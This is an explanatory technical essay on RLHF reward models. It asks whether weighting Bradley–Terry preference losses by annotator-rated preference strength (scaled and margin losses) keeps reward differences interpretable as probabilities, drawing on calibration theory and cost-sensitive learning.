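# Do weighted preference losses leave reward models with meaningful probabilities?

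## How comparisons become rewards and probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is a network that gives a prompt and its response a single score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the internal state at the last token into one number.

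The training data are mostly comparisons. An annotator (a person, or sometimes an AI model) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People find this easier than grading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate.

Suppose a language model writes responses A and B to one prompt, 100 annotators each pick one, and 80 pick A. If we draw one of these annotators at random, the probability p that they prefer A is 0.8. The odds are 4 to 1, and the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), are ln 4 ≈ 1.386. A reward model that fits these annotators should reproduce these log-odds.

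### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952, and analysts have long used it to rank sports teams. It gives each competitor a positive strength and sets the probability that i beats j to i's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

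Here σ is the logistic function. Its inverse gives the log-odds, so under this model the reward difference equals the log-odds. Any two scores 1.386 apart fit the pair above, such as 3.386 and 2, or −10 and −11.386.

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood. For each comparison, they subtract the loser's score from the winner's to get Δ, and they minimise the average of −log σ(Δ) over the dataset. This is a form of logistic regression. Each score is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last layer, so Δ is the same weighted sum applied to the difference between the two responses' features, and the label records which response won. The regression has no intercept because swapping the two responses must change a probability of 0.8 to 0.2. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the version with fixed features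 back to 1973. Modern reward models also learn the features.

With 80 votes for A and 20 for B, and Δ standing for A's score minus B's, the average loss on this one pair is

$$L(\Delta) = -0.8\,\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; 0.2\,\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

and its derivative with respect to Δ works out to σ(Δ) − 0.8. The derivative is negative while the predicted probability is below 0.8 and positive above it, so the loss has a single minimum, at a prediction of exactly 0.8 and a difference of 1.386. The loss there is 0.500. A prediction of 0.7 costs 0.526, one of 0.9 costs 0.545, and one of 0.99 costs 0.929, because the 20 people who chose B make overconfidence expensive.

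The 20 votes for B keep the fitted difference finite. If the data held a single vote for A and none for B, the loss on this pair would keep falling as the difference grew, without limit. Reward-model training data usually looks like this, because annotators typically compare a given response with one other response, once. Sun and Shen's paper contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry score to each of 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. Since no pair in reward-model training has its own 80–20 record, the network can only reach 0.8 by pooling pairs that resemble one another in its features. The algebra above gives the right target for that pooling but doesn't guarantee that a network reaches it.

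### What fixes the scale

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all differences alone, and therefore all probabilities. (Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can even have its own constant.) Multiplying the rewards is another matter:

| Change to the rewards | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.386 | 2 | 1.386 | 0.80 |
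| Add 10 | 13.386 | 12 | 1.386 | 0.80 |
| Double | 6.773 | 4 | 2.773 | 0.94 |
| Halve | 1.693 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.67 |

A scores higher than B in every row. Doubling the rewards squares the odds, from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1. Multiplying the rewards by any positive number other than 1 changes every probability except 0.5.

Sun and colleagues trace the unit of reward to variation among annotators. They assume that each response has a true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator picks the response with the higher total. Across randomly drawn annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. The annotator picks A whenever its lead in utility exceeds the net bias toward B, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. If the biases were spread s times as widely, the formula would become σ((r_A − r_B)/s), and no amount of comparison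 data could separate the size of the rewards from the size of s. The convention is to set s to 1, so one unit of reward means one unit of annotator noise.

The shape of the noise is also an assumption. If the difference between the two biases followed a standard normal distribution instead of a standard logistic one, the same 80% would correspond to a reward difference of 0.842. Bradley–Terry also constrains preferences across pairs. If 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the model implies 16-to-1 odds, about 94%, for A over C, regardless of what annotators would say about that pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the model a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems about right.

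A score on its own therefore does not give a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that systems that use rewards as confidence estimates, for example to decide which model should handle a query, need an additional calibration step to convert scores into probabilities. Lambert's textbook at one point describes the single output as the relative likelihood that a text is chosen, which only makes sense in comparison with a second text.

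### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 80% of them. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. In the bin for 40 to 49%, it rained 8 times out of 15, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. For a reward model, we would collect all the pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred and check whether that response was preferred in about 80% of them. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between prediction and frequency across the bins, weighted by bin size.

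Calibration is a fairly weak property of groups of predictions. Suppose a reward model assigns 80% to two equally common kinds of pair, and annotators split 60–40 on one kind and agree completely on the other. The model is calibrated at 80%, but its probability is wrong for every pair. A model that assigned 50% to every pair would also be calibrated if the responses were in random order, but it would be useless for predicting which response annotators prefer.

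A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which squares the error. Absolute error is not proper, because a forecaster can lower the expected loss by exaggerating. When the true probability is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for reporting 1.

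The Bradley–Terry loss is log loss applied to σ(Δ), and the calculation that gave 0.8 is an example of strict properness. As Silva Filho and colleagues explain, the expected value of a proper scoring rule splits into calibration loss and a term that measures how poorly the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Minimising their sum therefore favours predictions that are informative as well as calibrated, which rules out answering 50% wherever the data support a better prediction.

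### Which probability?

So far 0.8 has meant the share of a population of annotators who prefer A. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define this formally: for a given prompt and two responses, it is the probability that an annotator drawn uniformly from the population prefers the first. It is also the natural reading of Sun and Shen's derivation, where all the randomness comes from who happens to be judging. (They note that one can get the same formula by putting the randomness into the act of judging, in which case 0.8 could describe one wavering person.)

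Many datasets record a consensus label instead of this share, and the probability that a consensus label favours A differs from the share. If 80% of a population prefers A, the majority of three randomly drawn annotators favours A 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five does so 94.2% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly would learn a reward difference of 2.15 with three annotators or 2.79 with five, although the population log-odds are 1.386.

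Real pipelines can also filter out disagreement between annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which three to five annotators graded each pair from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar grades, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10% of tasks where those three grades were more than two points apart, and also the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. If our pair goes to three annotators who all regard the gap as slight, a two-to-one split averages to a third of a point, rounds to zero and is dropped. Only unanimous judgements remain, and 98.5% of those favour A, which corresponds to a difference of 4.16, three times the original. The filtering had a good motive, and agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.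 But the probability a model learns from such labels is no longer a share of annotators.

The gap also affects evaluation, because a model that perfectly predicts how people vote can look badly calibrated when tested against majority labels. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an oracle that predicts the exact vote shares on a dataset of sentence pairs. Each pair has 100 human votes and was chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about it. The oracle's top choice therefore always matches the majority label, but its confidence is often far below 100%. Measured against majority labels, its expected calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier.

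The probability could also mean the chance that A is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may prefer a longer response because it seems more helpful, or reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, so all 80 of our votes could have gone to a fluent mistake. When votes do track the truth, the vote share tends to understate the chance that the majority answer is right. If annotators are independently right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and neither answer is likelier beforehand, an 8-to-2 vote makes the majority answer more than 99% likely to be right. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found that the vote share was, on average, lower than the majority's accuracy across 39 human-labelled datasets with reference answers. On one of them, 800 questions about whether one text implies another with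 ten human judgements each, the expected calibration error of the vote share was 16.9%. Many preference pairs have no reference answer, and for those this reading of the probability is meaningless.

Work on "calibration" in RLHF does not always distinguish these. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) separates research on whether a language model's confidence in its own answers is justified from research on whether reward models are calibrated. Within the second group, Halpern and colleagues seek a different kind of calibration, in which the fraction of a set of reward functions that rank A above B matches the fraction of annotators who do.

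### Adding preference strength

A choice between A and B shows which one an annotator prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, which doesn't tell us which preference is stronger. In many annotation schemes, annotators therefore also rate preference strength by marking the winner as slightly better, better or much better. This rating is separate from the share of annotators who prefer A. If 80 out of 100 prefer A, all 80 might find it only slightly better, while the 20 who prefer B might feel strongly.

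Two simple changes to the loss make use of the grade. Write m for preference strength, with 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better, and Δ for the winner's score minus the loser's. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss of each comparison by its strength:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -\,m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models, subtracts an amount that depends on the strength inside the logistic function:

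$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

The margin need not equal the grade. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that Meta's researchers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

Suppose the model already scores A 1.386 above B, and one annotator marks A as much better. The ordinary loss is 0.223, and its gradient pushes the difference upward with strength 0.2. The scaled loss triples both figures, to 0.669 and 0.6. Under the margin loss, the input to the logistic function is 1.386 − 3 = −1.614, as if A scored lower than B, so the loss is 1.795 and the gradient's strength is 0.834. For a pair with this label, the scaled loss has three times the gradient of the ordinary loss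 at any score difference. The margin loss keeps its gradient close to full strength until the difference approaches the margin, after which the gradient shrinks.

The last step of RLHF then trains the language model, called the policy, to maximize this reward minus a KL penalty. The penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this step. Developers include it because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that drifts far from the responses the annotators saw can score highly with text that people would not like.

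Researchers disagree about what a reward difference of 1.386 means after training with a scaled or margin loss, and whether it can still be read as 80%. Developers who weight by preference strength mostly regard the weighting as a useful and harmless way to get more out of labels they have already paid for. Critics answer that it distorts the probabilities, because it can move the minimum of the loss away from the true share of annotators who prefer a response. Afsharrad and colleagues want to model strength directly by specifying how reward differences produce grades. Sun and colleagues argue that only the ranking matters, since a reward model that ranks responses correctly is enough for choosing good ones.

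## The case for weighting by preference strength

Some developers weight comparisons by preference strength because the ordinary loss ignores it. If one annotator finds a response much better than the alternative and another can barely tell two responses apart, each judgment counts as a single win. Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant this way in 2022. According to their account, quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), they kept a comparison only if the annotator expressed more than the weakest available preference, and then treated all comparisons as "binary and of equal weight".

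Most pairs in reward-model training carry a single binary label, so a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss has to infer the "distance" between two responses from similar pairs. A grade of preference strength supplies some of that information directly. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) makes a stronger objection, that the loss treats all pairs uniformly when a reward model should also capture distance. This goes a little too far, because a model fitted to one pair whose labels split 95–5 and another whose labels split 55–45 should learn very different distances.

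### HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced the scaled loss in October 2024, along with a dataset suited to it. Annotators first rated each response on its own for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then chose one of seven options: much better, better or slightly better in either direction, or "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The researchers left out a tie option to keep annotators from avoiding a choice.

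The filtering described earlier averages the three most similar grades for each pair and drops the pair if those grades differ widely or their average rounds to zero. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar grades are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. The filtering left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

Under these rules, the retained annotators agree on the winner in every surviving pair, so the weight of 1, 2 or 3 reflects only how much better they rated it. Two grades on opposite sides of zero can lie within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and such a split rounds to zero, which removes the pair.

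Wang and colleagues explain that multiplying a pair's loss by 3 is like drawing the pair three times as often, and that larger weights make the model learn more from responses that people know to be very different. Unlike the margin loss, the scaled loss doesn't require a score gap of any particular size, so it stays lower when the model already scores the better response higher. But if the model scores a much better response three points below the worse one, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss only 6.00. The researchers worry that a high margin loss on a correct prediction could pull the model away from it. This can't happen for that pair alone, since the gradient of the margin loss still widens the gap in the right direction, though a large update from one pair can disturb others.

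They also expect the scaled loss to cope better with annotation errors, because people pick the wrong winner more often when the gap is slight. For example, if 20 of 100 slight preferences and 2 of 100 strong ones are mislabeled, wrong labels make up 11% of the data. Giving slight preferences a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3 reduces the wrong labels' share of the total weight to 6.5% (26 of 400).

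The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not measure error rates by grade. The nearest evidence is that 93.4% of their strong preferences coincided with a gap of three or four points in the separate helpfulness ratings, while slight preferences most often coincided with a gap of one. The same annotators gave both, so this shows consistency more than correctness. The filter had also already removed pairs on which annotators slightly preferred different responses, where errors would probably be most common. Filtering clearly helped, since the reward model's benchmark score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the researchers put the pairs with wide disagreement back in, and to 92.3 when they also used all the grades instead of the closest three.

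### What the benchmark scores measure

The benchmark was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a good response and a worse one. A reward model gets a task right if it scores the good response higher. Its overall score is the average of its accuracies in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They applied the three losses directly to that model in one set of runs. In the other set, they first trained it by regression to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, then applied the losses.

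| Loss | Trained from scratch | Trained after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons, so only the scaled loss improved on that starting point. In models trained from scratch, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher than the regular loss on hard chat and 2.7 higher on safety, but 1.9 lower on reasoning. The researchers conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley–Terry matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotation, including preference strength.

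Gaps of about one point are weak evidence at best. Even if all 2,985 tasks counted equally, the sampling error on a score near 92% would be about half a point, although comparing models on the same tasks removes some of that. For all three losses, the researchers also chose among saved versions of each model by RewardBench score and reported the best. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a follow-up from NVIDIA, call the benchmark "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models. Top scores exceeded 95%, and some tasks contained giveaways, such as different formats for good and bad answers to mathematics problems.

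A more basic limit is that these scores measure only accuracy. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave each RewardBench score unchanged but turn a predicted probability of 80% into 99.9999%. A higher score is therefore evidence that weighting helps a model rank responses, but it gives no evidence either way about whether σ(Δ) still matches the share of annotators who prefer a response.

When Wang and colleagues say that Bradley–Terry models "are not calibrated", they mean that a reward has no fixed meaning, which is different from calibration as defined above. Their regression model's scores typically stay between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). Bradley–Terry rewards have no set interval; on RewardBench responses, those of their best model ran from −33.50 to 2.654, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the good one as the bad one. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron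 70B Reward*, the public description of that model, accordingly limits comparisons of quality to responses to the same prompt.

None of this counts against reading reward differences as probabilities. Bradley–Terry training leaves each prompt free to have its own constant, so a wide range of scores across prompts is compatible with perfect probabilities within each one. The released model is a poor test case anyway. After training with the scaled loss, the researchers used a method called ExPO, which takes the change in the network's parameters from the regression model to the scaled model and extends it by a factor of 1.52. This raised the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 94.1. It also moved the model past the point where the loss had left it, so its score differences reflect more than the weighting. (They went on to train policies with this reward model, which the section on the KL penalty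 covers.)

### Reward models that kept or dropped the weights

A model trained with the scaled loss soon topped the same leaderboard. In December 2024, Yang, Qu and Tan, in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, used about 80,000 public comparisons from the developer Skywork. These had no grades, so they had GPT-4o mark each winner as slightly better, better or much better. They report that changing the weights from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 10 improved performance, but give no figures for that change. Their final model scored 95.1, but it also had a larger scoring layer and averaged two separately trained models that scored 94.3 and 94.4, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

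Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained the same starting model once on Skywork's comparisons and once on INF's graded version of them. The model trained on the graded version scored 76.3 rather than 73.6 on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench, and 66.9 rather than 64.9 on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its JudgeBench scores were higher in mathematics and reasoning but lower in knowledge and coding.

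*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter model to test the weights 1, 3 and 10 directly on role-playing conversations. The paper calls the method a margin, but its formula multiplies the loss. Accuracy on pairs rose from 70.4% to 71.0%, and from 73.8% to 75.3% when the training data also included general-purpose comparisons. The average of four measures, including how often the top-scoring response is a good one, rose from 63.5 to 64.2 and from 66.3 to 67.9 in the same two settings. The gains in ranking are small, but they recur across datasets and research groups.

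NVIDIA's practice has varied. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the scaled loss for a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs because of the 2024 comparison. In that dataset, annotators from one vendor mostly gave grades near 2 in either direction, while those from another, who handled the multilingual pairs, mostly gave grades near zero. The researchers suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If the first explanation is right, the scaled loss gives one vendor's pairs more weight only because its annotators were trained differently.

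*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a later NVIDIA reward model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers trained it with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on 82,000 pairs, including the graded HelpSteer3 data, and did not weight by the grades. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), they switched to a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving a score and so has no Bradley–Terry loss to weight.

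### When a weight leaves the probability alone

The best theoretical argument for this side is a short proof. Take a prompt with two responses, A and B, and let p be the true probability that an annotator prefers A. Give the pair a positive weight w that stays the same whichever response the annotator picks. The expected loss is

$$L_w(\Delta) = -\,w\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; w\,(1-p)\,\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr) = w\,L(\Delta)$$

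The weight multiplies both terms of the loss, so it factors out. The derivative is w(σ(Δ) − p), which is zero only where σ(Δ) = p. The second derivative, wσ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), is always positive, so this point is the minimum. For the pair that splits 80–20, a weight of 3 raises the lowest possible loss from 0.500 to 1.501 but leaves the best Δ at 1.386. This is equivalent to counting each vote three times, which turns 80 votes against 20 into 240 against 60 and keeps the share at 80%.

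The same holds for a whole dataset. Its expected loss is a sum of such terms, one for each pair, and a model that can set every difference separately minimises the sum by minimising each term. Every difference would equal the log-odds whether the weights were 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 3 and 10. The argument works for any proper scoring rule, since multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. It doesn't cover the margin loss, which changes the input to the logistic function.

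A weight can vary randomly between annotators, as long as its average is the same among those who choose A and those who choose B. Weights based on the prompt's language or topic meet this condition. Preference strength meets it if, for each pair, the two groups feel equally strongly on average. The next section covers weights that depend on the label.

Researchers also weight pairs for reasons unrelated to strength. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights reward-model data because preference data come from mixed sources and often from AI judges. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a way to stop a reward model from relying on surface cues. The researchers estimate how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on parts of RM-Bench, work backwards to one weight per pair, and retrain. Those estimates depend on the pairs' labels,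 so the same two responses could receive a different weight if the annotator had chosen the other one, and the method can fail the condition in the proof even though it assigns one weight per pair.

### Weights as a choice of which pairs to fit

If every difference ends up at the log-odds anyway, it isn't obvious what the weights achieve. Statisticians have studied this question under the name of covariate shift, where the inputs a model meets in use have a different distribution from those in training, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The usual correction is importance weighting. For each input x, the weight is the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training:

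$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}\bigl[\ell(x)\bigr]$$

The weighted training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. We can also use this formula to work backwards from the weights in a scaled loss to the mix of pairs they imply. If a dataset has equal numbers of slight, clear and strong preferences, weights of 1, 2 and 3 train the model as if strong preferences made up 50% of the pairs. Weights of 1, 3 and 10 raise that share to 71% and leave 7% for slight preferences.

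Such a correction matters when no setting of the model matches the true relationship, as when one fits a straight line to a curve, and is unnecessary otherwise. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this result to Shimodaira in 2000. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended it to finite samples for a range of models that includes logistic regression. They proved that when the model can represent the truth, no method beats the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. When it can't, the weighted fit is the best possible in certain worst cases.

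Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted pairs dominate. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal numbers of each grade, weights of 1, 2 and 3 reduce the effective sample size to 86% of the actual number of pairs, and weights of 1, 3 and 10 reduce it to 59%. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a compromise, also from Shimodaira, which raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half would turn 1, 3 and 10 into 1, 1.7 and 3.2, close to the weights INF's developers started with.

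This makes it hard to claim that weighting is both useful and harmless, because each depends on a different condition. If the model is flexible enough to fit every pair, weights of this kind don't distort the probabilities, but given enough data they don't help either. With a less flexible model, they can improve predictions on the strong pairs at the expense of the others. Suppose annotators prefer the better response 60% of the time in one kind of pair and 95% in another, the two kinds are equally common, and the network can't distinguish them. Trained with the ordinary loss, it predicts 77.5% for both. If the first kind has weight 1 and the second weight 3, it predicts 86% for both, which is closer for the second kind, further off for the first, and too confident across the original mix. Ge and colleagues think that large modern models can come close to representing almost any true distribution,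 which would favour leaving the weights out. That argument is weaker when the dataset is small, and 6,766 pairs is small for a network with 70 billion parameters.

Economists face the same choice with survey data. Jed Friedman, in the World Bank's *Tools of the trade*, summarises a paper by Gary Solon, Steven Haider and Jeffrey Wooldridge, whose main advice is to be clear about the purpose of the weights. Analysts need weights to describe a population from a sample that over-represents some groups, but may or may not need them to estimate causal effects. Some analysts hope to gain precision by giving more weight to observations they expect to be less noisy, but Friedman reports a case where this made the estimates less precise. The argument for giving strong preferences more weight because they contain fewer errors uses the same reasoning, so it also needs a check that the weights improve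 precision.

Weighting is better justified when an observation's chance of entering the sample is related to the outcome. Weighting each observation by the inverse of that chance corrects for the selection. HelpSteer2's filter selects in this way because it drops pairs according to how annotators voted. It removes many pairs with slight preferences, so inverse weighting would give the remaining slight pairs more weight, whereas the scaled loss gives them less.

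Solon, Haider and Wooldridge also recommend running the analysis with and without weights. If the estimates differ, either the model is missing something or the sampling is related to the outcome. Developers could easily do this by training one model with the regular loss and another with the scaled loss, then comparing their predicted probabilities on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of model but compared their accuracy.

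### Counting intense preferences for more

There is also an ethical argument that people who care more about an outcome should have more say in it. In the earlier case, 80 annotators find A slightly better and 20 find B much better. With equal votes, A wins by 80 to 20. If slight preferences have a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, A still wins by 80 to 60, but if strong ones have a weight of 10, A loses by 80 to 200. A developer who wants this result does not want the vote share. The weights also depend on which response each annotator chose, so the proof above does not show that weighting preserves the probability.

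Whitfill and Slocum (2025) also prove, in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, that no algorithm using only which response won each comparison can always pick the model the developer would prefer. Suppose one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another is slightly better on two others. If the medical fix is worth 100 and each small improvement 0.2, the first model is far better, but it loses two of the three comparisons. The proof uses two developers who agree about the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Both produce identical data, so any algorithm picks the same model for both, even though they would prefer different ones.

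Supporters of weighting argue that Bradley–Terry can't recover the strength of a preference because it estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The log-odds are about the same in both cases, even though dangerous health advice can do much more harm than a spelling mistake.

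Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to get the better response, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The annotators reported that this took about 6–10% longer per pair than a plain choice. In one experiment, the researchers chose between models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts picked a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the alternative in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on plain choices. In a full training run on the real data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% for stated amounts and 51.1% for plain choices). Weighted by willingness to pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on stated amounts did worse on pairs that differed only in style (55.6% against 66.7%),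 a trade-off one would expect if it gave more weight to the pairs that people cared about.

This is good evidence that intensity carries information that choices lack, but it gives less support to the scaled loss. Whitfill and Slocum point out that on an ordinary rating scale a 5 is not five times as good as a 1, and the same goes for grades of 1, 2 and 3. INF's developers could replace those weights with 1, 3 and 10 because nothing in the annotation fixes the ratio. The theorem also does not settle whose preferences should count for more, since it concerns one developer's preferences. Money would be a contentious unit for comparing people because the rich can pay more. The researchers divide each annotator's figures by their standard deviation, which puts everyone on the same scale but also erases any real difference in how much people care overall.

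They also give up the probability on purpose. They train the reward difference to match the stated payment by minimising the squared error, so a difference of 1.386 is an amount of rescaled money. If the average payment is the same, the difference is the same whether 80% of annotators prefer A or all of them do.

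## The case that weighting distorts the probabilities

The proof that weighting preserves the probability applies only if annotators who choose A feel as strongly, on average, as those who choose B, and they may not. When A is clearly better, most people who pick it will probably grade it "better" or "much better", while the few who pick B may see little difference between the two. Votes for A then have larger weights than votes for B, which moves the minimum of the loss.

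### What the scaled loss estimates

Let p be the probability that an annotator chooses A, w_A the average weight among annotators who choose A, and w_B the average among those who choose B. The expected scaled loss on the pair is

$$L(\Delta) = -\,p\,w_A\,\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-p)\,w_B\,\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

Its derivative is (p·w_A + (1−p)·w_B)·σ(Δ) − p·w_A. This rises steadily with Δ, so the loss has a single minimum, where

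$$\sigma(\Delta^*) = \frac{p\,w_A}{p\,w_A+(1-p)\,w_B}, \qquad \Delta^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

The log-odds move by log(w_A/w_B). If the two averages are equal, this term is zero and the prediction is p.

Suppose that, for the pair that splits 80–20, the 80 annotators who choose A have an average weight of 2.5, and the 20 who choose B all find it slightly better and have a weight of 1. A gets 200 units of weight and B gets 20, so the best prediction is 200/220, or 0.909. The reward difference rises from 1.386 to 2.303, and a developer who reads the predicted probability as a share of annotators would conclude that 91 in 100 prefer A.

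Weighting can also reverse the ranking. If 60 of 100 annotators find A slightly better (weight 1) and 40 find B much better (weight 3), A gets a total weight of 60 and B gets 120. The loss is lowest when the model gives A a 0.333 probability of being preferred, so the model should score B above A even though most annotators prefer A.

In both examples, σ(Δ) is a share of total strength rather than a share of people. If each vote is counted as its weight, positive for A and negative for B, the average vote is p·w_A − (1−p)·w_B, which is 1.8 in the first example and −0.6 in the second. The reward difference always has the same sign as this average, so a positive average means A comes out ahead and a negative one means B does.

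*Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2011) proves a general version for classifiers where each error has its own cost. The best decision depends on the average signed cost, and the weighted loss on any input is a constant times the ordinary loss at the shifted probability. One of Scott's examples is a charity deciding whom to write to. It should send a letter if the person's average donation exceeds the cost of mailing, even if they will most likely give nothing.

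The scaled loss therefore works for someone who wants intense preferences to count for more and accepts the weights as a measure of intensity. The objection is to reading the result as the probability that an annotator prefers A.

The range of the weights limits the error. With weights from 1 to 3, the log-odds move by at most log 3, about 1.10, so a true probability of 80% can come out anywhere from 57% to 92%. Only majorities below 75% can reverse. The weights of 1, 3 and 10 that INF's developers used widen that range to 29–98% and allow majorities of up to 91% to reverse. The probabilities for nearly unanimous pairs hardly change. For example, if the average weight is 2.5 for the majority preference and 1 for the minority, a true 99% becomes 99.6%.

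A weight that is fixed for each pair can still correlate with the label across a group of pairs that the network can't tell apart. This is why weighting raised the prediction from 77.5% to 86% in the earlier example. Votes for the better response came mostly from the pairs with a 95% majority and a weight of 3, so their average weight was 2.23, compared with 1.22 for votes against it.

### Costs, base rates and chest X-rays

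Researchers knew this formula long before anyone trained a reward model, because they often want a classifier to treat some errors as worse than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a large credit-card transaction, which a bank may sensibly refuse even if it is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much.

One way to build such a classifier is to estimate probabilities first, then set the decision threshold according to how bad each type of error is. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the classifier should predict "positive" only when the probability exceeds 0.8. Another way is to keep the threshold at 0.5 and change the training data. Elkan proves that multiplying the number or weight of negative examples by t/(1−t) makes a threshold of 0.5 give the same decisions as a threshold of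 t on the original probabilities. For a threshold of 0.8, the factor is 4. A case with a true probability of 0.8 then gets a score of 0.5, so the decisions are right but the scores are no longer the original probabilities.

Elkan also shows how to adjust probabilities when the base rate (the overall frequency of positive cases) changes. The adjustment multiplies the predicted odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. If positive examples become 2.5 times as common relative to negative ones, predicted odds of 4 to 1 become 10 to 1, the same change as in the first example above.

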